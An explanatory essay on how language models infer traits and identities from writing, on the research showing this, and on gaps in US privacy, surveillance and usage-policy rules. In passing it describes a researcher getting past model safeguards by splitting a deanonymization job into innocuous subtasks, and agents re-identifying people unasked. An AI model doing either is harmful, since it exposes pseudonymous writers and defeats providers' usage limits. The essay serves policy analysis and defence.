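# Governing what language models can read from text: where existing rules fall short and what has been proposed

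## What text analysis by language models is, and where rules can apply to it

Text analysis means extracting information from writing, including the facts it states and what a reader could infer about the writer. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on very large amounts of text and can read, summarise, classify and write language. Companies, researchers and governments use LLMs to extract names and dates from documents, sort posts by topic and judge the mood of a complaint. LLMs can also estimate a writer's age, income or political views from text that mentions none of them (attribute inference), and can sometimes identify the person behind an anonymous or pseudonymous account (deanonymization).

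Few rules explicitly mention these activities. Any rules that cover them come from laws on AI models, personal data, government surveillance and discrimination, or from the terms AI companies set for their customers. These rules apply at different points between the writing of a text and its consequences for the writer.

### What a model does with a text

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give a plain account of the machinery. A model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. During training the network works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths, known as weights, whenever the model makes mistakes. Afterwards the model can take in text it has never met. It passes the words through successive layers, each producing a more abstract representation than the one before,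 while a mechanism called attention picks out which words matter most to the meaning of the rest. The user supplies a text and a question in ordinary language, and the model writes an answer. (Engineers call this running of a finished model "inference". Attribute inference is only one of the things a user can do with it.)

Keyword search only matches words that appear in the text. If someone writes on a forum that she missed the last Northern line train after a late shift on the ward, a search for "London" or "nurse" won't find her post. An LLM, if asked, will probably answer that she lives in London and works in a hospital. Counting words has the same weakness as keyword search. *An AI-Powered Research Assistant in the Lab* (2025), a guide for social scientists, warns that the limits of word-frequency and dictionary methods can affect a study's results.

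Earlier classifiers did better than word counts, but their builders had to gather documents, label each one with the right category and train a program on the labelled set. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) describes this approach as standard and often satisfactory, but hardly usable where labelled documents are scarce. An LLM can work with few or no labelled examples, as long as someone can describe the categories in words.

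The user also doesn't have to know the categories beforehand. Social scientists call it deductive coding when the analyst sorts text into predefined categories, and inductive coding when the categories emerge from the reading. A researcher who starts by dividing goals into intrinsic and extrinsic, for example, may find that many real people's goals fit neither category cleanly. The evidence for LLMs is older and firmer on deductive coding, especially with two categories. *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026) tested inductive coding by comparing the themes that GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, found in open survey answers with those that human coders found. Inductive analysis is the bigger change for anyone watching a population, because an analyst can ask what is unusual in a million messages without first deciding what to look for.

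A single general-purpose model can do all of this. The same model that summarises a medical article can also profile a stranger, with no change to the software and no separate product to license. A spam filter, by contrast, has one task, so a regulator worried about spam filters can inspect one.

Text analysis by language models is also cheap. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, had 59 models sort 1,000 short posts about academic research into five categories, including sarcasm. The best low-cost models agreed with the reference labels roughly 97 to 99 per cent of the time, and several could sort 50,000 posts for a few dollars. A person spending one minute on each post would need more than 800 hours. The accuracy figures deserve some caution because two AI models wrote the posts, and the same two models and a third labelled them. Haman kept only posts on which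 all three agreed, so the test measures agreement on clear cases. Small models that run on a personal machine did much worse, and one scored 4 per cent on the hardest sarcasm. Haman also reviews earlier work on interviews in which the models' errors varied with the characteristics of the people speaking. Such errors are more serious when the result decides how an official or an employer treats someone than when it is used in a survey.

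### From a collected text to a decision

A firm might screen job applicants by reading what they have written online. Five steps lead from an applicant's old forum posts to a rejection letter, and a different kind of rule applies to each.

1. Someone collects the text. The firm copies the posts from a website or buys them from a data broker. Data protection law attaches here, and so does surveillance law when the collector is a government.
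2. A developer makes a model available. It may host the model on its own computers and let customers reach it over the internet, or it may release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. Rules on models impose duties according to what a model can do or how much computing power went into it. Rules on access, export controls among them, limit who may have it.
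3. The provider sets terms. The provider is the company that develops or supplies the system, and its usage policy states what customers may not do with it. This is a private contract, which the provider enforces if anyone does.
4. Someone runs a query. The screening firm, which is the deployer because it uses the system for its own purposes, asks the model whether the applicant seems reliable, or ill, or likely to join a union. Rules on applications attach at this point by forbidding or regulating particular uses. Data protection law can return too, since a trait that a model infers about a person may itself be personal data. US intelligence agencies have minimization rules, which limit how long they keep, how they search and how they share Americans' information collected in foreign intelligence work.
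5. An output leads to a decision about a person. The applicant does not get the job. Discrimination law may apply, as may duties to explain a decision or to have a human review it.

Several parties are involved in this chain, and possibly none of them sees all of it. The data broker does not know what the model will be asked. A provider that hosts its model can record the queries, but a developer that released the weights cannot see them. The applicant takes part in the first step and is affected by the last, often without learning about the steps in between.

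A rule can therefore work as intended at its own step and still achieve little. Limits on collection do nothing about text that someone lawfully gathered ten years ago and can only now analyse. Rules on decisions cover only decisions that a court or regulator would recognise, and a stalker looking for an address makes no such decision.

### Practical obscurity

For most of the history of record-keeping, the main protection for people in the applicant's position was that the available information about them was too tedious to gather and connect. Lawyers call this practical obscurity, a term from the US Supreme Court's 1989 decision in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*.

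*Electronic Access to Information and the Privacy Paradox* (Davis, 2001) describes the case. A reporter investigating Charles Medico, a businessman whose company had won defence contracts, allegedly in exchange for contributions to a congressman, asked the FBI for Medico's rap sheet under the Freedom of Information Act. A rap sheet is a compiled history of arrests, charges and convictions. The FBI had released its information on three of Medico's brothers, who were dead, but withheld his because he was alive. An appeals court sided with the reporter because the separate entries were public at the local agencies that had made them, so the government could hardly claim that compiling them created a secret.

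The Supreme Court disagreed. It saw a "vast difference" between records that a diligent search might find in courthouses and police stations around the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". The U.S. Department of Justice, which won the case, concluded in its guidance *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989) that federal agencies could withhold rap sheets as a category, regardless of who asked or why.

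Davis, who directed a freedom of information centre at the University of Missouri, thought the doctrine was bad because it makes a public document private when it is hard to find, and the more records the government computerises, the less it has to disclose. Information about individuals also often reveals something about officials. After examining more than 60 lower-court opinions, Davis concluded that the decision had sharply narrowed what the public could obtain. This is a serious objection to restoring obscurity by law, because obscurity has always hidden misconduct as well as private life.

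The general idea does not depend on the dispute over government files. Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, argued that society relies on difficulty and expense, rather than law, to protect much of privacy. Nobody needs a statute against reading the contents of a closed bag from across the street, because nobody can do it. Surden calls such a barrier a latent structural constraint. It is a by-product of the state of technology, and it works much as a legal right would, by keeping other people from doing something. It is more fragile than a legal right because a new technology can remove it suddenly, without a vote by any legislature. Surden advised looking for these unwritten protections early and deciding deliberately which ones to keep. Surden did not conclude that the law should replace every barrier that falls, since these barriers also block harmless and useful conduct,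 and a statute can be aimed more narrowly.

Pseudonymous writing online had this sort of protection. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, conclude from their experiments that it no longer holds. They say the models use clues that a skilled investigator would also notice, but that finding them now takes less effort.

### Surveillance and spying

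The Court in 1989 had lists of arrests in mind, which are a different kind of material from what people say to one another. For conversations, the most useful distinction is between surveillance and spying. *AI and Spying*, a 2025 law-journal article by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, illustrates it with a private detective. A detective hired to put someone under surveillance reports where the person went, whom they met and what they bought, while one hired to spy bugs the house, taps the phone and reports what the person said.

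Computers made surveillance cheap decades ago. Phones record locations, bank cards record purchases, and storage costs so little that companies keep all of it. Spying stayed expensive because somebody still had to listen to the recordings and make sense of them. Censors could block posts that contained certain words, but this was crude and easy to get round. Schneier argues that automatic summaries remove the need for a human listener. An LLM can reduce an hour's meeting to a page and sort millions of conversations by topic. If the conversations have been stored, people can also use it to find out who discussed a certain subject last month, who told a certain person to act, or who is planning to attend a protest. An earlier version of the argument, Schneier on Security's *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, dates from December 2023. Its claim about labour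 has held up, since a few dollars for 50,000 posts is roughly the price it would lead one to expect.

Schneier gives less support for his forecast of who will do the spying. He expects advertisers to push technology companies into it, and he says Google stopped using the content of Gmail messages for advertising because keyword data was poor. This explanation is a guess about Google's motive. It may be right, but fear of angry customers would explain the decision equally well.

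The two activities are also harder to tell apart when a model does the reading. A model can infer where a person lives and whom they see from their words alone, and the surveillance report contains the same kind of information. Much of this text is on public websites, so it can be collected without a hidden listening device.

### Three kinds of governance gap

A use of text analysis can escape control because no rule covers it, because a rule exists but the use doesn't meet the conditions that trigger it, or because nobody can check whether people obey the rule.

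A missing rule was at issue in early 2026, when the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War disagreed about the terms on which the military could use Anthropic's models. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble those scattered records into a picture of a person's whole life. Amodei runs Anthropic and was arguing its case, but in March Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) also reported that few laws limit what the government can do with AI. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that the department already had sufficient policy and that the dispute was more about personalities and politics. Internal policy does provide some constraint, though a department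 can change its own policy.

The *Reporters Committee* decision protects privacy when somebody asks a federal agency for a record, a trigger that does not fit text analysis by language models. Davis quotes a scenario that Harry Hammitt, an expert on the Freedom of Information Act, described shortly after the ruling. A news organisation sends reporters to courthouses across the country, types up the criminal records they find and builds its own database of named people. Legally, this invades nobody's privacy. A company that runs an LLM over public posts is in the same position, because it has not asked any agency for a record.

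Usage policies often contain rules that nobody can check. A provider may forbid customers to unmask anonymous writers, but it can enforce the ban only if it recognises the attempt. Lermen and colleagues describe how an earlier researcher, Li, got past a model's safeguards by dividing the job into tasks that each looked harmless, such as summarising an interview or searching for a scientific paper on a certain subject. When users run an open-weight model on their own machines, the provider does not see even these separate tasks.

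These gaps need different repairs. Where no rule exists, a legislature can write one. Where a rule exists but its trigger doesn't cover the case, the legislature can redraft the trigger. Where nobody can check whether a rule is followed, another prohibition doesn't help. Checking requires evidence, such as query logs, and an auditor with the right to read it.

### Dual use, and when to write the rules

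Lawmakers would struggle to define which text analysis to prohibit. A historian, a moderator looking into threats, or a violent former partner could each ask a model to read a set of posts and describe their author. Text analysis is dual use, meaning that it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends, and the wording of a request often doesn't show which. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) reviews the work of Maas, a scholar of AI governance who is sceptical of bans on AI techniques because the techniques are either dual use or do not correspond neatly to any harm that a lawmaker could identify. Bans on particular outcomes have a better record, but they require someone to specify the harm, which is harder for unfair profiling from text than for the use of AI in nuclear command and control. Maas proposes to focus on capabilities, but lawmakers would still have to decide which capability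 to regulate when the dangerous one is the ability to read.

Timing makes the rules harder to draft. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, rules are easy to impose but nobody knows which ones are needed, and by the time its effects are clear, businesses and habits have formed around it and resist change. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed. Their survey will not resolve this dilemma for text analysis, because the 2026 edition concentrates on risks from the most advanced systems and drops privacy, which the 2025 edition covered.

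*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge saw some hope of managing the dilemma and favoured forms of control that adapt as evidence comes in. Later experience supports him. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article reviewing forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds that governments have often managed new technologies well when the way they caused harm was already familiar. Nuclear power and civil aviation turned out safer than their critics feared, partly because a limited number of competent organisations ran the equipment and could build precaution into it. The article counts diffuse and weakly defined capabilities among the hard cases.

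Text analysis by LLMs is an unusual hard case for regulation because the capability is very diffuse but the way it does harm is familiar. The Supreme Court described the danger of combining scattered facts in 1989. Lawmakers have known about the problem for some time, but it is harder to control, and how much control is possible depends a good deal on how developers release their models. The few companies that host the leading models can keep records and change their terms, but nobody can recall an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it.

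## What language models can learn about people from their writing

Researchers have tested whether LLMs can identify who wrote a text and whether they can guess facts about the writer that the text doesn't state. The evidence on identification is stronger, mostly because a name is either right or wrong and researchers can often check it.

Precision is the share of a system's identifications that are correct. Recall is the share of all findable people that the system correctly identifies. Raising one usually lowers the other. If the system gives a name only when it is almost certain, most of its names will be right but it will miss many people. Whoever runs the system can choose how certain it must be before it gives a name.

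### Finding the person behind an account

Lermen and colleagues, who published their results in February 2026, ran two kinds of experiment. The first used an agent, a model that can search the web and choose its own next step. To be able to check its answers, the researchers collected 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose public profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. An LLM summarised each user's posts, removing names, web addresses and account handles but keeping details such as universities, home towns and hobbies. The agent then had to identify each user. It named 226 correctly, named 25 wrongly and gave no name for the other 87. It therefore identified 67 per cent of the users (its recall), and 90 per cent of the names it gave were correct (its precision).

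Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per person correctly named. That price depends on the sample being full of traceable people; if only one account in a hundred were as traceable as these, the same agent would cost about $150 to $600 per person correctly named.

Results on Reddit, a large network of discussion forums, were more mixed. The agent correctly identified 13 of 25 academics and misidentified 5. It correctly identified 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice, and misidentified 1. Many of the career posts discussed software jobs in general terms, so they contained little to search for once the researchers had removed the direct identifiers.

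An agent on the open web is difficult to study, because nobody can tell how much of the work the search engine is doing. For their second kind of experiment the researchers built a pipeline that matches one fixed set of accounts against another, in four stages:

1. Extract. An LLM reads a person's posts and writes a short profile of whatever might identify them, such as their job, interests and passing remarks about their life.
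2. Search. Software turns each profile into a list of numbers, arranged so that profiles with similar meanings get similar numbers, and picks out the candidates closest to the target.
3. Reason. An LLM compares the target with this shortlist and chooses the likeliest match, or none.
4. Calibrate. The system scores its confidence in each match, and the operator discards those below a chosen level.

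The baseline adapts a 2008 method by Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, who identified people in anonymous Netflix film ratings by comparing them with public ratings elsewhere. That method needs structured data such as ratings, unlike the new one, which works on ordinary prose.

| Matching test | Accounts to match | Candidates | Older method, recall at 99% precision | LLM pipeline, recall at 90% precision | LLM pipeline, recall at 99% precision |
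|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 987 | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| Same user in different Reddit film communities | 9,781 | 9,781 | 0% | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| Same Reddit user before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 67.3% | 38.4% |

The LinkedIn test starts from a known person and looks for their pseudonymous account, as a stalker might. Most of the improvement came from the reasoning stage, since search alone reached only 4.4 per cent recall at 99 per cent precision. The 45.1 per cent figure is less solid than it appears, because it corresponds to about 445 right answers and four or five wrong ones, so a couple more mistakes would change it substantially. In a separate experiment on the number of candidates, the researchers report 33 per cent recall at the same precision with the same 89,000 candidates. The two results at 90 per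 cent precision are much closer (54 and 55 per cent).

More candidates made the task harder, but only gradually. At 90 per cent precision, recall fell from 68 per cent with 1,000 candidates to 55 per cent with 89,000. The researchers extrapolate from this trend to about 45 per cent with a million candidates, but have not tested this.

The film result is so much lower because the researchers kept only opinions about films, and nearly half the users had mentioned only one film in both places. People are easier to find when they write more. At 90 per cent precision, recall was 3 per cent for people with one film in common and 48 per cent for people with ten or more.

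Lermen and colleagues also wrote a version of the paper for ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In its abstract, they reach the same conclusion about practical obscurity but give no figures. They mention the LinkedIn and film tests but not the one that splits Reddit accounts by time.

### When most people are not in the database

People whose identity researchers already know are not typical of pseudonymous users. Someone who links to LinkedIn from a Hacker News profile, for example, isn't hiding. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their profiles were easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, even with the direct identifiers removed. They also note that two halves of one Reddit account may resemble each other more than a person's official account resembles their secret one. Their recall figures are therefore probably too high for careful users. They expect the rate of wrong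 names to be about the same for truly pseudonymous accounts, because they see no reason for a well-calibrated system to guess wrongly more often about ordinary people. This is reasonable, but they have not measured the rate for such accounts.

A bigger problem for anyone using the results is that every LinkedIn profile in the test had a matching account among the candidates. Suppose instead that an agency runs the system on 10,000 accounts, only 100 of which have a match in its database. At 45.1 per cent recall, the system would find about 45 of the 100. In the original test, 99 per cent precision meant one wrong name for every 99 right ones, so the system gave a wrong name for about 0.46 per cent of accounts (45.1 divided by 99). At that rate, it would give about 45 wrong names for the 9,900 accounts without a match, so about half of the agency's roughly 90 names would be wrong.

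This calculation assumes that accounts without a match draw wrong names at the same rate as accounts with one. Lermen and colleagues keep the two rates separate in their own formula, which in simpler notation is:

precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match and R is recall. W is how often the system gives a wrong name for an account that has a match, and F is how often it gives any name for an account that has none. With π at 0.01, R at 0.451 and both W and F at 0.0046, precision is just under 50 per cent.

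The LinkedIn test can't be used to estimate F, the rate of wrong matches for accounts whose owner is not in the database, because every account in the test had a match. F could well be higher than W, the rate of wrong matches for accounts whose owner is in the database. The right person usually ranks above the lookalikes, so if that person is missing, the best lookalike ranks first.

The researchers measured F on Reddit by adding 5,000 accounts that had no match, using the pipeline without its final calibration stage. They report that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, an operator could keep 90 per cent precision and still find at least 9 per cent of the people who could be found. An operator can therefore keep precision from falling to half by setting a stricter threshold for a match and accepting lower recall. In the example, a cautious agency would find perhaps nine of the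 100 people and wrongly name one.

The one-in-10,000 claim is less secure. To keep 90 per cent precision when only one account in 10,000 has a match, the system can wrongly name at most about one in a million of the accounts without a match, and 5,000 accounts are far too few to establish that. The result implies that the researchers saw no wrong names among the 5,000, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.06 per cent. At that rate, a search of a million accounts with 100 findable people among them would find nine of those people and could wrongly name about 600 others. In the example with 10,000 accounts, the same rate would produce only about six wrong names.

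### Interviews with the names removed

On December 4, 2025, Anthropic published the transcripts of 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer had asked people how they use AI at work. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, looked at the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned published work. An agent with web search tried to find each publication. It gave seven matches its highest confidence rating, and Li accepted six after checking them by hand. Some of the six involved a thesis, which has a single author and so identifies the interviewee, while a match to a paper with several authors only narrows the interviewee to one of that group. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

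Li notified Anthropic the day after the release and suggested taking the data down. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts and had been advised not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li's paper quotes an interview script for the general workforce in which people were told that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Many participants could have understood this as a promise of anonymity, regardless of what the consent form said.

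Lermen and colleagues repeated the exercise on 33 of the scientists. They identified 9, apparently misidentified 2, and got no answer for the other 22. They also had to judge the matches by hand, so neither study has a firm error rate. Both studies tried to identify scientists only from transcripts that looked promising. Of all 125 scientists, the earlier study identified about 5 per cent and Lermen and colleagues about 7 per cent.

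Later in 2026, Li's group went through all 1,250 interviews and reported 43 verified matches, or 3.4 per cent (Wen and Li, 2026, *AgentDoxx*). They still lacked the true identities, so they also built a test with known answers. They took 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to their own web pages, and had an LLM write an interview for each that hinted at facts from those pages. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones. The five best of 15 model set-ups each identified 47 to 48 per cent of the people.

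The gap between 3.4 and 48 per cent mostly reflects differences between the samples. Everyone in the second group had chosen to publish details about themselves, and Wen and Li caution against reading their figure as an estimate for the population. Their findings on confidence probably apply more widely. For the six strongest set-ups with web search, between 18 and 45 per cent of all the names were right, compared with 89 to 97 per cent of the names that the models rated as high-confidence. An attacker can therefore discard most of the wrong names with almost no effort by keeping only the high-confidence ones.

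Two of the five best set-ups used open-weight models. Three open-weight models could identify 15 to 28 per cent of the people without web search, using only what they had learned in training, so cutting off a model's access to search would not remove this ability.

An agent may also identify someone without being asked. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks that involved combining anonymous records with other data, and the agents sometimes linked a record to a named person when the task didn't call for it. They did so more often when asked. On the sparsest version of the Netflix re-identification problem, the agents recovered 79 per cent of identities, against 56 per cent for a classical matching method. A rule that forbids only deliberate re-identification would not cover cases where nobody asked for it.

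### Naming an author from a single text

All of these systems needed either the web or a list of candidates to identify a writer. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (November 2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues gave a model one text and asked who wrote it, without web access or a list of candidates.

Their most striking test used 15,136 peer reviews that 3,342 researchers had written anonymously for ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public. One team member, who had helped run the conference, ran this test alone, so the others never saw the reviews. Claude Fable 5.2, the best of the five models in the test, named the right reviewer 55 per cent of the time. It also gave the right username for 31 per cent of Reddit comments posted after its training data ended, and for 69 per cent of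 those by people who had posted more than 500 times in the past year.

*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) had criticised earlier studies of LLMs and authorship as unreliable because they relied on obvious clues in the text and did not keep test texts separate from training data. Using private reviews and newly published comments addresses the second problem. The first remains to some extent, since reviewers return to favourite topics and any reader in the field might notice. Even so, an obvious clue harms a person who wanted to stay anonymous as much as a subtle one does.

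The method works only on people whose writing was in the model's training data. Claude Opus 5.5, a slightly older model, identified none of the 91 stories by unknown authors, and it was right less than 2 per cent of the time about writers it had labelled as completely unknown to it. Accuracy also varied widely by subject. Fable 5.2 named the author of 79 per cent of comments in a forum on the C++ programming language but only 13 per cent in one on anthropology. Desai and colleagues suspect that AI companies train more heavily on programming forums. A prolific pseudonymous user in a technical community is therefore at risk from this particular method, while someone who rarely posts is fairly safe from it.

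When Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 25 per cent or more, it was right 87 per cent of the time. In 0.3 per cent of its answers, it gave a wrong name with a confidence of 80 per cent or more. A teacher or an editor checking a handful of texts would rarely see this error, but at the same rate a million comments would produce about 3,000 wrong names, each with a confident explanation.

People disagree about what language models have changed in investigations like these. Lermen and colleagues point to speed more than skill, since their agents took minutes to do what might take an investigator hours. Nico Dekens of ShadowDragon, which makes intelligence software, took the same view in MIT Technology Review's *How LLMs could supercharge mass surveillance in the US* (2026), comparing the models to "a competent investigator".

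This account fits the web searches and the LinkedIn matching, but it fits the peer reviews less well. A senior scientist can sometimes recognise a colleague's style, but it is hard to imagine anyone reading thousands of unsigned reviews and naming the right author more than half the time without a list of candidates. Models are also getting better at this quickly. Fable 5.2 identified nearly twice as many Reddit comments as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier, and Lermen and colleagues used models from late 2025. Considering only what a good detective could have found will therefore lead people to underestimate the newest models.

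### Guessing traits that the text does not state

Attribute inference does not require knowing the writer's name. An insurer or a political campaign may only want to know that the writer is about 50, divorced and short of money.

Staab and colleagues set the pattern for this research in 2023 with *Beyond Memorization*, which showed that LLMs could infer location, occupation and income from online posts with high accuracy. In the usual test, which *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) defines formally, researchers give the model text from users whose traits they know and count how many of its guesses match the true values.

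Later systems divide the work among several agents. In 2025, Du and colleagues reported that AutoProfiler, a system of four LLM agents, extracted personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85 to 92 per cent accuracy, according to Lermen and colleagues. Du and colleagues still had to search LinkedIn by hand to see whether the profiles led to real people.

A single accuracy figure can mislead, because some traits are much easier to guess than others. *GraphProfiler* (2026) covers age, education, income, current home, birthplace, occupation, relationship status and sex. A random guess is right about half the time for sex, but only a quarter of the time for income, which the study divides into four bands. *GraphProfiler* also instructs the model to answer "Unknown" when the text gives no support, and not to guess from stereotypes. Both are sensible precautions for a researcher, but a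 commercial user could drop either one to get an answer about everybody.

Personality and mood are harder to infer. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) compared models' estimates with a ten-item personality questionnaire. On whether a person "has an active imagination", one model scored 0.15 for agreement with the questionnaire and another about 0.003, where 1 would be perfect. On a tendency to find fault with others, the scores were 0.17 and slightly below zero. The models struggled to judge how people handle stress when the conversation did not mention it, and could misread people who showed no emotional highs or lows. They did better on a looser measure that accepts answers one point off, but on a five-point scale, a model that always answers "three" will be within one point of everyone except those at the extremes.

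MIT Technology Review reports that LLMs can also infer a writer's native language, which it says normally only an expert could do, but it gives no error rate. The profiles that Lermen and colleagues extract from Reddit comments include political opinions, but the researchers scored only whether two accounts belonged to the same person. A pipeline can match accounts well and still be wrong about somebody's politics, so their results are not evidence that it infers political opinions accurately.

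A model's wrong guesses about a person's traits are harder to catch than its wrong guesses about who owns an account. A person wrongly named as the owner can deny it, but someone a model has marked as unreliable may never find out. A prediction about future behaviour may also have no true answer to check it against. Whether such guesses count as personal data is a separate legal question.

### Defences for the writer

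The oldest defence is to remove names and places. *Beyond PII* (2025) describes browser extensions that highlight such details before a user sends a message to a chatbot. They flag a city's name but are not very effective when the writer mentions a landmark found in only one city.

Wen and Li measured how much several defences help, using 143 of their synthetic interviews. Because they chose interviews in which at least one model set-up had already identified the person, the identification rate was high before any defences were applied, averaging 75 per cent across the 12 set-ups.

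- Masking names and other labelled details with standard software brought the average down to 62 per cent, and at least one set-up still succeeded on 85 per cent of the interviews.
- Paraphrasing the masked text as well brought it to 46 per cent.
- Removing the phrases that a small model, trained on earlier attacks, had marked as identifying brought it to 35 per cent.
- Replacing true details with plausible false ones brought it to 34 per cent.

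Masking does little because the clue is often an ordinary phrase, such as a job description next to a project and a date. False details work better, but several models detected the contradictions, attributed them to errors in the transcript and still named the right person. False details also make the text untrue, which defeats the purpose of publishing an interview, and they can harm people who are wrongly identified as the interviewee. Across the main experiment, when a model had the right person in its search results but chose someone else, it usually named a specific individual with no connection to the interview.

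Instructing the model to protect privacy reduced the average the most, to 22 per cent. In more than a third of the cases where the model then withheld the name, it had already found the name during its search. An attacker who writes the model's instructions can omit the privacy instruction.

Many people now edit their writing with a chatbot for reasons other than privacy, and this incidentally gives them some protection against having their personal traits inferred. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) found, across more than 880,000 texts, that LLM editing makes styles more alike, reducing the variation in complexity by 21 to 50 per cent while keeping the core content. Scimex's summary of the work, *Chatbots are making our writing more similar but losing the identity and personality behind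 it* (2026), reports that the researchers could infer writers' personal traits less accurately from the edited texts.

Rewriting text is less effective at preventing identification. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tested whether an AI company could work out who had sent it anonymous prompts, and found that several rewriting tools made a negligible difference. Desai and colleagues found that rewriting by AI gives partial protection. The protection is probably limited because rewriting changes a person's style but keeps the content, which Lermen and colleagues mainly relied on to identify people. For example, a nurse who mentions keeping snakes and playing the mandolin can still be recognised from those details after an AI rewrites the text.

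Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites could limit bulk downloads of users' posts, which would at least slow large searches. Such limits would not protect posts that have already been copied, and Desai and colleagues point out that deleting old posts does not remove them from existing models. A writer who becomes careful today can therefore protect only what they write from now on.

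## Who uses these tools, and when the rules came

Much of the public evidence about who analyses people's writing with AI comes from US federal agencies, which have to publish lists of their AI systems. Information about other governments and companies comes from lawsuits, journalists and the AI developers. Some uses are documented in an agency's own records or in sworn testimony. The evidence for others, including the best-known example, AI screening of foreign students' social media, comes from anonymous officials or a plaintiff's allegations.

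### What US immigration agencies have disclosed

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs US border control and immigration enforcement. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) counts 238 uses of AI in the inventory DHS published in January 2026, almost 40 per cent more than six months earlier. Law enforcement is the most common purpose, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

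The clearest case of an LLM reading text about people is the tip line of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that arrests and deports immigrants. According to *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in DHS's inventory, the model writes a short English summary of each tip submitted online, whatever language the tip is in, and recommends a category from a fixed list. Analysts use the summaries and categories to find urgent tips sooner. Palantir, a data-analysis company, supplied the system, which has run since May 2, 2025 on commercial models that ICE did not retrain. A summary can introduce errors, for example by leaving out "I think" and so presenting a suspicion as fact. The person described in a tip is usually not the person who wrote it, so these errors affect someone who doesn't know the summary exists.

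ICE also uses generative AI to extract addresses from rap sheets and warrants. DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* describes these documents as hard to read and slow to process by hand. The Supreme Court's 1989 decision lets an agency withhold a rap sheet from outsiders, but it doesn't limit how the agency uses the rap sheets it holds. Hendrix cites reporting by the news site 404 Media, which obtained the tool's user guide. According to that reporting, the tool shows potential deportation targets on a map and gives each address a confidence score.

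Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which screens travellers, has a tool for searching social media. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) says in its entry *Open Source and Social Media Analysis* that the tool detects and translates text, recognises images and offers possible matches for an officer to check. It can also find phone numbers and email addresses that CBP did not have. DHS classifies the tool as natural language processing, a broad term for software that handles text, so the entry does not establish that the tool uses an LLM. DHS also answers "No" to whether the tool involves personally identifiable information, which is hard to reconcile with searching for a traveller's phone number.

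### The screening of foreign students

In March 2025, senior State Department officials told Axios about "Catch and Revoke", an effort to cancel the visas of foreigners who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the effort included AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts. Three trade unions led by the United Auto Workers later sued the government over the programme. UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) repeats the claim about AI reviews, but cites Axios as its source. Secretary of State Marco Rubio declined to say how officials found people, because they were still looking for more.

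The best evidence comes from a different lawsuit, *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, which went to trial in July 2025. Peter Hatch, a senior ICE official, testified that a "Tiger Team" had formed to look into student protesters. Good Morning America reported that Hatch was directed to Canary Mission, a pro-Israel website that listed more than 5,000 names, and that analysts were told to look into them. In January 2026, the court released trial records that include dossiers on five pro-Palestinian students and scholars. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trial Evidence Reveals Concerted Effort to Deport Noncitizens for Their Political Speech* says DHS personnel prepared the dossiers, and its list of the documents names no AI tool. The unions quote Hatch as saying that a normal unit of analysts could not have handled the work, which suggests that people did much of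 the reading.

The government could have reached its published numbers without AI, too. US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides applications for work permits and green cards, completed 12,502 social media checks for "anti-American ideologies" in the 2025 fiscal year. At an hour per check, that is a year's work for about six full-time employees. The unions base their argument on a much larger number, the 55 million visa holders whom the State Department says it vets continuously. Spending an hour on each would take about 27,500 people a year, so nobody is reading all their posts by hand. But continuous vetting may consist mostly of checking names against government databases, in which case neither people nor software are reading most of the posts.

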